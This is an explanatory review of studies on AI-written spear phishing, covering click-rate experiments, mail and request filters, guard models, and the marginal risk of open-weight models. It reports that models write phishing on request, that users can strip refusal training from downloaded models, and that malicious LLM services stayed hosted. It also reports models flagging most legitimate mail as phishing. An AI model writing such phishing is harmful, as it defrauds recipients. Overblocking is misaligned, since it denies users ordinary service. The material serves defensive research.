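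The team also asked 70 people to rate a smaller set of emails. Half saw AI-written phishing and half saw real phishing, both mixed with harmless emails. The AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 on a five-point scale of suspiciousness, and the real phishing averaged 4.44. People who saw the AI-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails, which averaged 3.11.

That last result may have more to do with the harmless emails, which came from the Enron archive, than with the phishing messages. Office mail from more than 20 years ago can look odd to a stranger. The participants also saw screenshots of phishing written for other people, so they couldn't spot wrong details that the intended recipient might have noticed.

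### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Ratings like these don't show whether anyone would click. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. They circulated the results in 2024 and published the journal version in 2026. The participants had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

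The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group received a generic email adapted from real spam, and another received one written by human experts. For the other two groups, GPT-4o collected public information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email. In one of these two groups, researchers could correct the information or the text before sending the email.

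The table adds 95% Wilson intervals. Except for the experts' 13 of 24, the counts come from working backwards from the published percentages.

| Email | Recipients who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

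The AI-written emails clearly did better than the generic one, but the tie with the human experts is much less certain. The groups were so small that the true click rate for the automated emails could be up to about 28 percentage points higher or lower than the experts' rate.

The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote one email about a research project that would suit everyone in their group, and addressed each recipient by name, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's work and interests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the experts would have done if they had tailored every email.

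The experts' result is even harder to interpret because a formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of their 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance.

With human corrections, the click rate for the AI emails was only two percentage points higher than without them. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the group with corrections, mostly by changing a few words. Participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it easier for the automated system to find the right person online. The system built an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases.

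### From clicks to money

A click is not yet a loss, because the recipient may still become suspicious before entering a password or paying. Heiding and colleagues therefore estimated what a click is worth to a fraudster:

expected income per email = p × q × m

Here p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payout, and m is the average payout. The team used an industry estimate of $136 for m. It found no good data on q for phishing, so it used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing, with 2.35% as the middle value. On these figures, an automated email brings in an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72, compared with $1.73 for an email written by the human experts.

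The automated and expert emails bring in nearly identical incomes, but their estimated hourly profits differ because the calculation assumes one minute of human time for an automated email and 30 minutes for an expert one. At US wages, phishing with automated emails earns about $66 an hour more than an average job would, while phishing with expert emails earns $31 less. The team's headline claim, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, therefore depends mainly on saved time and hardly at all on persuasiveness.

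The 30-minute figure is a reasonable guess for the time an expert needs to research and write an email to one person. When the team replicated the AI's work by hand for four targets, it needed about 34 minutes per target. But the 54% click rate in the same calculation comes from an email that the experts wrote once for a whole group, which would have taken far less time per recipient. The calculation therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of AI over group emails written by experts.

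### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives the same click rates, 54% when criminals use AI for phishing and roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. Microsoft writes that "we are seeing" these rates, which suggests that it observed them in real attacks. It names no study, and the article's only footnote refers to the company's own *Digital Defense Report* from 2025.

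According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, that report gave the same two rates and said AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match those of Heiding and colleagues, and a separate Microsoft document attributes the 54% to "AI-automated" emails, the researchers' term. Their experiment is very likely the source, although the SC Media article doesn't cite it. If so, the 54% means that 14 of 26 volunteers clicked, and it doesn't describe attacks on Microsoft's customers.

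Microsoft's comparison also leaves out the human experts, who reached 54% without AI. The gap between 12% and 54% mostly reflects the difference between an old spam text and a message tailored to its reader. Microsoft calls this a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is a 350% increase.

### An experiment on a university's staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested far more people in a more realistic setting. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff members at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular awareness training. The staff knew that an exercise was coming but not when. The university let the emails through its spam filter, so the results show only how people responded to them.

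The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. Small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, used it to write personalized emails to 3,310 of them. A security researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, using the same kind of information and spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person.

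| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by open-weight models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalized emails because they divide clicks by emails sent, while their other rates use emails delivered. They compare this with a combined rate of 3.9% for the two generic emails and conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate.

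That conclusion overstates the effect, because the groups contained different kinds of people. Nobody could write a personalized email to an employee without public information, so these employees all received generic ones and made up most of the generic groups. They may click less often whatever the email contains. Fortunately, the team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

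| Public information about the recipient | Personalized by models | Generic, by GPT-4o | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Low | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information about them, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%. Against that baseline, personalization raised the click rate by roughly three quarters instead of almost tripling it, but the difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

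People with the most public information about them clicked on personalized emails only half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which made the emails vaguer. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email to someone in this group reused 17% of the words in their profile, compared with 18% for the other groups. People with a large public profile may also be more careful with unexpected mail. They clicked slightly less often on generic emails too, but that difference could be due to chance.

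### People against models

People clicked on the human-personalized emails more than twice as often as on the models' emails. The click rate for the human-personalized emails is less precise, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 34%, and all of them came from one experienced researcher. However, the models were much faster and cheaper, needing about 45 seconds and $0.03 per email. In the time the researcher took to write 100 emails, the models could have written more than 900, which at their measured click rate would have led to nearly 100 clicks instead of 24.

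In the experiment with 101 volunteers, by contrast, the automated emails did as well as the human ones. This may be because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better emails than the small models in Braunschweig, or because the human experts' email was weaker, since they had not tailored it to each person. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which reason matters more. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, which Czybik and colleagues summarize, emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and emails by people using psychological techniques reached up to 79%.

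The difference between the 54% in one experiment and the 10% in the other doesn't show that Claude is five times as persuasive, because the recipients were in different situations. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails that matched their interests, while the university's staff had just been warned about phishing and reminded to delete anything suspicious. Two earlier exercises at the same university in 2024, both with generic emails, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so its staff were fairly cautious even before this experiment.

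### The senior volunteers

After testing which models would write scam messages aimed at older people, Heiding and Lermen sent some of the resulting emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, so the click rate per email was lower, at about 4.5%.

These emails came from five developers' models, both open-weight and closed, so the results can look like a ranking:

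| Model family | Emails with a click | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 of 91 | 8.8% | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| Claude | 1 of 22 | 4.5% | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| Grok | 3 of 83 | 3.6% | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| GPT | 0 of 33 | 0% | 0% to 10.4% |

The email counts add up to 269, but the paper's text gives a total of 268. The difference is too small to affect anything else.

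The intervals for Meta and GPT overlap between 4.5% and 10.4%, so both could have the same true click rate. If they do, and eight of the 124 emails from these two families lead to a click, all eight would come from Meta's 91 emails about 8% of the time by chance. That is not especially rare, and it is even less surprising given that Meta and GPT are the best and worst of five results.

Even in a larger sample, a model could owe its clicks to a more tempting offer, because the emails followed different templates. The researchers also sent only emails that the models had agreed to write. The results therefore don't show that GPT's emails are less convincing, or that an open-weight model like Meta's is more dangerous to older people.

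The overall figure of 11% is more informative, though it comes from a small group of volunteers. They knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious than usual. One volunteer who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam.

### When personal details backfire

The Braunschweig results suggest that more information about a recipient doesn't always make an email more effective. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Engineered Persuasion* with 180 working adults in the United States. Each participant described their job, and GPT-4o wrote them eight phishing emails using increasing amounts of that information. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

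| Information given to the model | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detailed emails scored slightly higher on average. The most detailed emails scored 7.6 points higher than the least detailed ones (95% interval: 4.1 to 11.1). On the question of opening the link, only the most detailed emails differed clearly from the least detailed ones.

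The participants also explained what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails more or less convincing. In about two thirds of the comments on personal details, they said the details made an email more convincing, and in the rest they said the details made it less so. The negative comments were mostly about details that were wrong or vague. One person who doesn't write lesson plans received an email about them, and another received an email that mentioned a kind of events team their employer doesn't have.

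Even an accurate message could come through the wrong channel. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because a real request would have come by phone or workplace chat. Even when the facts about a person's job are correct, the model's assumptions about how the workplace operates may be wrong, and people who work there notice these mistakes.

In this experiment, the participants supplied the basic facts. A fraudster who relies on web searches would start with less reliable information and probably make more mistakes. Such mistakes might help explain why the people in Braunschweig with the most public information clicked less often, but Czybik and colleagues did not measure how many of their emails contained errors. The 70 people who rated emails for Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tended to find the more personalized ones less suspicious, but the emails were written for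 other people, and the raters could not tell whether the details were true.

Francia and colleagues also found that personalization may reduce reporting, which would leave an employer's security team less able to warn other employees. Among people who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% with the least information to 28% with the most, while the share who would only have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%.

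These results all record what participants said they would do. The participants were looking for phishing, had no option to ignore an email, and could not click on anything. The comparison between levels of detail is more trustworthy than the percentages, which don't predict how often the same people would click at work.

### Why open and closed models remain uncompared

None of these experiments shows whether real recipients are more likely to click on messages from closed models than on those from open-weight models. Heiding and colleagues tried several models but sent only emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they had too few participants to compare models. Francia and colleagues used only GPT-4o. In Braunschweig, open-weight models wrote the personalized emails and GPT-4o wrote a generic one, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of personalization. The team also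 trained its open-weight email-writing model on examples invented by GPT-4o, so a closed model influenced those emails too. The experiment with older volunteers included both open-weight and closed models but recorded only 12 clicks across five model families.

Czybik and colleagues list three earlier field studies of AI-written phishing that were larger, with between about 9,000 and 37,000 participants, but had other aims. All three compared AI-written emails with human ones, and they used fixed templates instead of writing to each person individually.

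A proper comparison would give an open-weight and a closed model the same information and instructions, and randomly assign each recipient to one of them. It would need many recipients, because the differences between good models may be small. An 80% chance of distinguishing click rates of 10% and 15% requires about 680 recipients per model. Distinguishing 10% from 12% requires about 3,800 per model, or nearly everyone who took part in the Braunschweig study.

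Even then, the result would apply only to the two models in the experiment. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B are both open-weight, but their emails received quite different ratings for persuasiveness. To compare open and closed models in general, researchers would have to test several of each, preferably of similar ability.

Refusals also make the comparison harder. If the closed model declines to write some of the emails, leaving out the intended recipients could bias the results, because the remaining emails may be the more harmless-looking ones. Counting those recipients as people who did not click would combine the model's persuasiveness with its willingness to help. Both results are useful, but they measure different things, so a study would have to report them separately.

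Privacy rules can also determine which models researchers can use. Czybik and colleagues ran their models locally partly because the university did not want its employees' personal data to leave the researchers' control. They also tried ChatGPT on a small group of people who had consented, and found that it produced better profiles than the local models. They did not measure whether those profiles would have led to more clicks.

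## Whether filters catch the messages

A filter can stop phishing by reading the request before a model answers it, or by reading the finished message when it reaches the recipient's mailbox. Different people control the two filters, and only the mailbox filter works against a fraudster who runs a downloaded model.

### Who can screen requests and who can screen messages

Whoever runs the model can screen requests: the company for a closed model, the host for an open-weight model behind an API, and the user for a downloaded copy. Fraudsters who run their own copy have no reason to filter their requests, but filters are still useful when an organization runs a downloaded model for its staff or customers, because the people typing the requests don't control the computer.

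Email providers, employers and security companies can screen incoming messages no matter which model or person wrote them. But a mailbox filter has no access to the request made to the model, so it has to infer the sender's intent from the message and whatever else is known about the sender. It also can't screen phone scripts, which don't pass through a mailbox.

Of the 18 defenses that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 15 work on text that a model has already written, and only three work on requests. One of them, Paladin, uses both. Its developers altered Llama and Qwen models to add a hidden tag when they answer a phishing request, so that a filter can recognize the tag later. This helps only if the fraudster uses a model altered in this way.

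### Detection rates, false alarms and the MCC

A filter's detection rate is the share of phishing messages that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags by mistake. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are phishing.

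The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error in one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP (true positives) is the number of phishing messages the filter flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. FP (false positives) is the number of legitimate messages it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number it lets through. An MCC of 1 means perfect sorting, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

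Suppose a filter checks 100 phishing and 100 legitimate messages and raises 5 false alarms. If it catches 90 of the phishing messages, its MCC is

(90 × 95 − 5 × 10) / √(95 × 100 × 100 × 105) ≈ 0.85

If it catches only 50, the MCC falls to about 0.50.

Precision and the MCC both depend on how much of the mail is phishing. Many test sets are about half phishing, while in most people's mail the share is far lower. The table shows what happens to a filter that always catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail:

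| Share of mail that is phishing | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.38 |

In the last row, five out of six warnings are false, although the filter itself is exactly as good as in the first.

### Ten detectors on human and machine-written text

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors on public collections of human-written and machine-written messages. Five of the detectors came from academic papers and five from outside academia, including the widely used spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. The team ran each detector as released, without retraining it on the test data.

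Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the machine-written text. SecureNet, the best academic detector, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Some detectors' scores were already low. PiMRef, which checks messages against a store of known facts about organizations, scored about 0.08 on both kinds of text.

Chen and colleagues caution that this overall gap does not prove that machine-written phishing is harder to detect in general. The human-written and machine-written messages came from different collections, which may also differ in subject, age and the kind of legitimate mail they include. The study also tested mainly how detectors handle text. A working mail system can use other information, such as the sender's history, so its detection rate could be quite different.

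Their analysis of persuasion suggests one reason the gap might be real. They scored the messages for 21 combinations of persuasive tactics, such as appeals to authority combined with friendliness. In human-written mail, phishing messages scored higher than legitimate ones on every combination. In machine-written mail, phishing messages scored higher on only two combinations, and legitimate messages scored slightly higher on 12. Language models apparently write ordinary mail persuasively too, so persuasion is a weaker warning sign when a model may have written either kind.

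### When only the generating model changes

In part of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched collections by giving six models the same requests through the same procedure, so that only the generating model differed. Three were closed (GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude) and three came from open-weight families (DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral, a small model from Mistral).

Every detector's detection rate changed significantly with the model that wrote the messages, but not in the same direction. SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing messages, while an XGBoost detector based on writing style caught 87.8%.

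XGBoost looks 12 times better on that measure, but both detectors had an MCC of about 0.20 on DeepSeek's messages, probably because XGBoost raised many more false alarms. If half the messages in this test were legitimate, the published figures imply that XGBoost flagged about 72% of the legitimate ones and SecureNet almost none. XGBoost would then give its users frequent false warnings, while SecureNet would miss nearly all the phishing.

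To test whether open-weight and closed models differ as groups, one can average each detector's MCC over the three models of each kind:

| Detector | Open-weight models: mean MCC (range) | Closed models: mean MCC (range) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.22 (0.20 to 0.23) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| T5-Phishing | −0.13 (−0.15 to −0.09) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.41) |
| PiMRef | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
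| ScamLLM | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.55) | 0.50 (0.47 to 0.53) |
| SecureNet | 0.49 (0.20 to 0.64) | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.35) |
| Email Agent | 0.32 (0.31 to 0.33) | 0.35 (0.32 to 0.39) |
| Rspamd | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.32) | 0 (all three 0) |
| SpamScanner | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| SpamAssassin | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.32) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.36) |
| PhishingV3 | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.49) | 0.49 (0.47 to 0.50) |

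Five of the ten detectors did better on text from the open-weight models, and the other five did better on text from the closed ones. The average MCC across all ten was 0.245 for open-weight models and 0.248 for closed models.

For most detectors, the score ranges for open and closed models also overlap. The ranges are completely separate only for T5-Phishing and Rspamd, and one of these detectors scores higher on open models while the other scores higher on closed models. Rspamd scored exactly zero on all three closed models, probably because it gave every message in those tests the same verdict.

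Differences among open-weight models or among closed models can be larger than those between the two groups. SecureNet scored 0.64 on both Llama and Ministral but 0.20 on DeepSeek, about the same as on Claude. PhishingV3's lower average for open-weight models comes entirely from DeepSeek. Three models of each kind are too few to rule out a modest difference, but these results give no reason to expect phishing from open-weight models to be easier or harder to filter.

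The models write phishing messages differently. For example, 37.1% of GPT's messages directly told the reader to visit a link or page, compared with 83.6% of Gemini's. A security company that tests its filter only on phishing written by one model therefore can't assume it will work on phishing from another.

### Language models as phishing detectors

Most of the detectors in the benchmark are specialized programs. Other researchers have tested general-purpose language models as phishing detectors, and the results vary widely.

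*Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) reports some of the best F1 scores, averaged across five email collections. F1 combines the detection rate and precision, and its maximum is 1. The closed model GPT-4 averaged 0.961, only slightly above the open-weight Llama 3 8B at 0.949. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the task, averaged 0.932. However, several of the collections had been public for many years, so some of the emails may have been in the training data for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

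High accuracy on a balanced test can also hide a false-alarm problem. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three closed models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. When the models received the same instructions but only 20 of 200 emails were phishing, precision was 58% for GPT-4o, 68% for Claude and 34% for Grok, so about two thirds of Grok's warnings were false. The exact figures are uncertain with so few phishing emails, but precision is expected to fall when phishing is rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the warnings.

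False alarms also became more common in other languages. Hasan and colleagues translated a set of mostly legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi:

| Model | False-alarm rate in English | Average in the other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude raised the fewest false alarms on the original emails, but nearly twice as many as GPT-4o on the translated ones. Translated emails may read less naturally than emails written in those languages, which could explain part of the increase.

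### How much the instructions matter

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, covering 11 models, ten sets of instructions and 2,000 machine-written emails, half of them phishing. The table gives each model's average rates over six general instructions, which ranged from very cautious to very permissive. The last column gives the MCC calculated from those average rates.

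| Model | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 61.5% | 11.1% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 57.5% | 9.8% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 94.7% | 51.7% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 72.2% | 25.0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Open-weight | 46.4% | 19.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 56.6% | 32.8% | 0.24 |
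| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 54.5% | 32.1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 32.8% | 15.1% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 94.6% | 81.2% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Open-weight | 43.5% | 24.6% | 0.20 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly all the phishing but also blocked 70% of the legitimate mail, which would make an inbox unusable. The five best models by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) were all closed, but two other closed models did no better than the open-weight ones. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the phishing emails, which may have affected its score.

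The instructions often made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-4o mini missed fewer than 1% of the phishing emails under one set of instructions and 97% under another. Averaged over all 11 models, the most cautious instructions let through 7% of the phishing emails and blocked 57% of the legitimate ones. Instructions that put efficiency first let through 55% of the phishing emails and blocked 26% of the legitimate ones.

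More specific instructions about what to check produced much better results. With them, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, and Grok 4.1 Fast caught 96.7% at 5.0%. But Litvak shows that these results depended heavily on the test emails. Nearly all the legitimate ones linked to the sender's own website, although real senders often link to another company's service, such as a shared document or a video call. Of 100 additional legitimate emails with such links, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% and Grok blocked 89%. Under the same instructions, Grok had blocked only 1.1% of the original legitimate emails. Detection also fell sharply, by up to half on some models, for phishing that satisfied the check.

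Litvak rated the 110 combinations of model and instructions with a score that heavily penalizes false-alarm rates above 10%, and found only four attractive for practical use, even before allowing for those weaknesses.

Newer models still flag many legitimate emails as phishing. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave 1,500 emails to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the open-weight models Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick, and Jev, a commercial model that returns only a decision and a confidence score. All four caught more than 92% of the phishing, but only 65% to 71% of the emails each one flagged were phishing. Since about half the emails were phishing, each model must have wrongly flagged roughly a third or more of the legitimate ones.

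This test was unusually hard because the models saw only each email's sender address, subject line and a few summary facts, such as the number of spelling errors and whether there was a link. The false-alarm rates might have been much lower if they had also seen the body. In another example of an open-weight model beating a closed one, Nemotron reached 78.9% accuracy and Gemini 76.2%. Llama 4 Maverick was last at 72.8%.

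In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails six times. ChatGPT processed them all but rated them inconsistently. Copilot was accurate and reliable on the emails it processed, but did not process all of them. Gemini often returned partial or malformed answers. A chatbot's rating of a single email is therefore weak evidence, especially if the user asks only once.

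### Filters that read the request

Request filters have been more accurate than most mailbox filters, but in easier tests. For *GuardPhish*, Mishra and colleagues trained five small classifiers to separate phishing requests from legitimate ones. On about 14,000 requests held back for testing, the best classifier, a version of DistilBERT, was 98.27% accurate, making roughly 240 mistakes, and the weakest was 95.52% accurate. These classifiers can run in front of an open-weight model without changing its weights, which matters because the same team found that such models often write phishing on request.

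The 98.27% probably overstates how well the classifier would work on real requests. The test requests came from the same scenarios and templates as the training requests. GPT-4o mini wrote the requests for phishing websites, emails and text messages, and Grok wrote the legitimate ones, so the classifiers may have learned, in part, to tell the two models' writing apart. Mishra and colleagues published averages over both classes but no separate false-alarm rate.

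Among the open-weight models that labeled the dataset, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Small wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the legitimate requests, while Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 each wrongly flagged more than a fifth. Many of these false alarms were requests for help recognizing phishing, such as how to spot a web address that imitates a well-known company's.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, who also compared 18,000 phishing emails, tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They gave each model 1,750 requests for spear phishing messages. They repeated the test with a written policy describing the kind of request to look for, and again with instructions to give evidence on each point before deciding.

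| Guard model | Detection rate by default | With a written policy | With evidence on each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

By default, the guard models missed at least four fifths of the requests. A host that installs one without adapting it to phishing may therefore have very little protection. The written policy greatly improved all three models. Asking for evidence improved WildGuard further but made the other two worse.

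The improved rates are close to a best case, because the same team wrote both the policy and the requests it describes. The test included only malicious requests, so it could not measure false alarms. A policy that flags personalized, persuasive messages might also block a lot of ordinary marketing.

The team measured false alarms for a classifier it trained itself. In a test of 375 requests, the classifier caught 168 of the 175 malicious ones and flagged none of the 200 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 98.13%. With only 200 harmless requests tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary writing requests a day would wrongly block 15,000 of them.

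This test was probably easier than real use too. The malicious requests were variations on only 35 originals, so the training data almost certainly included requests very similar to those in the test. The harmless requests came from the Enron archive, so the classifier could learn to distinguish them from the malicious ones by subject and period, as could the earlier detector by Saha Roy and colleagues.

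Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect malicious intent in incomplete requests, so that a service could intervene early. It caught 97% of the malicious fragments but wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones.

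## What open weights and model capability change about misuse risk

A fraudster who runs a downloaded model can avoid every filter on requests. That adds to the danger only if the fraudster couldn't have got a similar message some other way, such as from a closed model or by writing it themselves. This added danger, called the marginal risk, therefore depends on what the fraudster would have done instead.

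Suppose fraudsters write 1,000 messages a month with downloaded models. Without those models, they would have written 700 through closed services and 200 by hand, and given up on the other 100, so open weights add 100 messages. Without any language models, they might have written 400 by hand, so language models as a whole add 600. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the "added risk" because they are comparing against different alternatives.

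### Six elements of a risk assessment

In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues listed six elements that an assessment of marginal risk should cover (*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). They checked seven earlier misuse studies against the list and found six incomplete, including Hazell's study of spear phishing.

| Element | Kapoor and colleagues on Hazell's study | What later studies add |
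|---|---|---|
| The threat: who would do what, with what resources | Clear: low-skilled fraudsters who leave the writing to a model | Tests of longer frauds, such as romance scams |
| Existing risk without open models | Partial: examples, but no estimate of the overall harm | Click rates for generic and human-written phishing |
| Existing defenses | Little analysis of how well they work | Tests of mail filters on human and machine-written text |
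| Evidence of marginal risk | None | Very little |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Partial | Tests of request filters and of models as phishing detectors |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Not analyzed | An estimate of a fraudster's income with its assumptions stated |

Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with an incomplete assessment isn't necessarily flawed; it just doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

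Later research has addressed the second and third elements most, though both still have gaps. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues point out that criminals may have used AI for the real phishing emails in their comparison that date from 2023 onward, so the sample can't be assumed to show phishing without AI. The Braunschweig experiment bypassed the spam filter, one of the main defenses.

There is still almost no evidence on the fourth element. Czybik and colleagues showed that small models running on the researchers' own computers could write personalized emails that drew more clicks than generic ones, so a fraudster doesn't need a closed service for that. But no experiment has measured how much worse off fraudsters would be if they had only closed models.

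Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to sexual images of real people made without their consent and found that open models added considerable risk, because these models made such images much easier to produce than older software had. They judged the risk that open models added through automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of open models, such as private use and independent research, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

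Another weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open-weight model makes phishing 5% more profitable than the last, every release looks minor compared with what was already available. But ten such releases would together raise profits by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards.

### Accounts, logs and bans

The strongest argument that open weights matter for phishing is that a company can monitor the use of a closed model it runs, but not of a model that others have downloaded. One request for a delivery notice looks like ordinary business writing, but five hundred from one account, each naming a different recipient and parcel, look much less ordinary. A company that runs a closed model can notice this pattern, close the account and keep the log for investigators. With a downloaded model, there is no account to close or log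 for anyone else to inspect, and users can also remove the model's refusal training.

Kapoor and colleagues note that a service hosting an open-weight model knows which model its customers are using, so the model's developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host.

The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the company imposes it and how much a new account costs. Suppose a new account costs $20. If the company closes each account after 1,000 phishing messages, bans add two cents to the cost of each message. If it closes each account after 20, they add a dollar, more than half of the $1.72 that Heiding and colleagues estimated an automated phishing email brings in. The $20 is hypothetical, and outside testers cannot measure how quickly companies catch fraudsters, so the real deterrent effect is unknown.

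Controls on hosted models limit misuse only if companies use them. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied malicious services built on language models in 2023. They found 198 malicious projects on two public hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, and reported them that autumn. Of these, 150 were still available in March 2024. Both platforms had user accounts and could have removed the projects. They left most of the projects up, so during those months their customers faced little more control than someone running a downloaded model.

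Withdrawing a model can be more effective. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues had tested stopped working. A service built on an open-weight Llama model was still running that March, but so was one built on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had not retired.

### Why the difference may be small

One argument against open weights having a large effect on misuse risk is that several closed models also write phishing messages when asked plainly. A fraudster who can get a usable email from a closed service gains little from a downloaded model, apart from privacy and protection against bans.

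Writing messages is also a small part of the work of phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for signs that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had led to more phishing. Phishing reports to the FBI did not increase notably from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of attacks rose gradually until March 2023, dropped suddenly, and then stayed roughly stable into the second half of 2024. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a program that gave away domain names.

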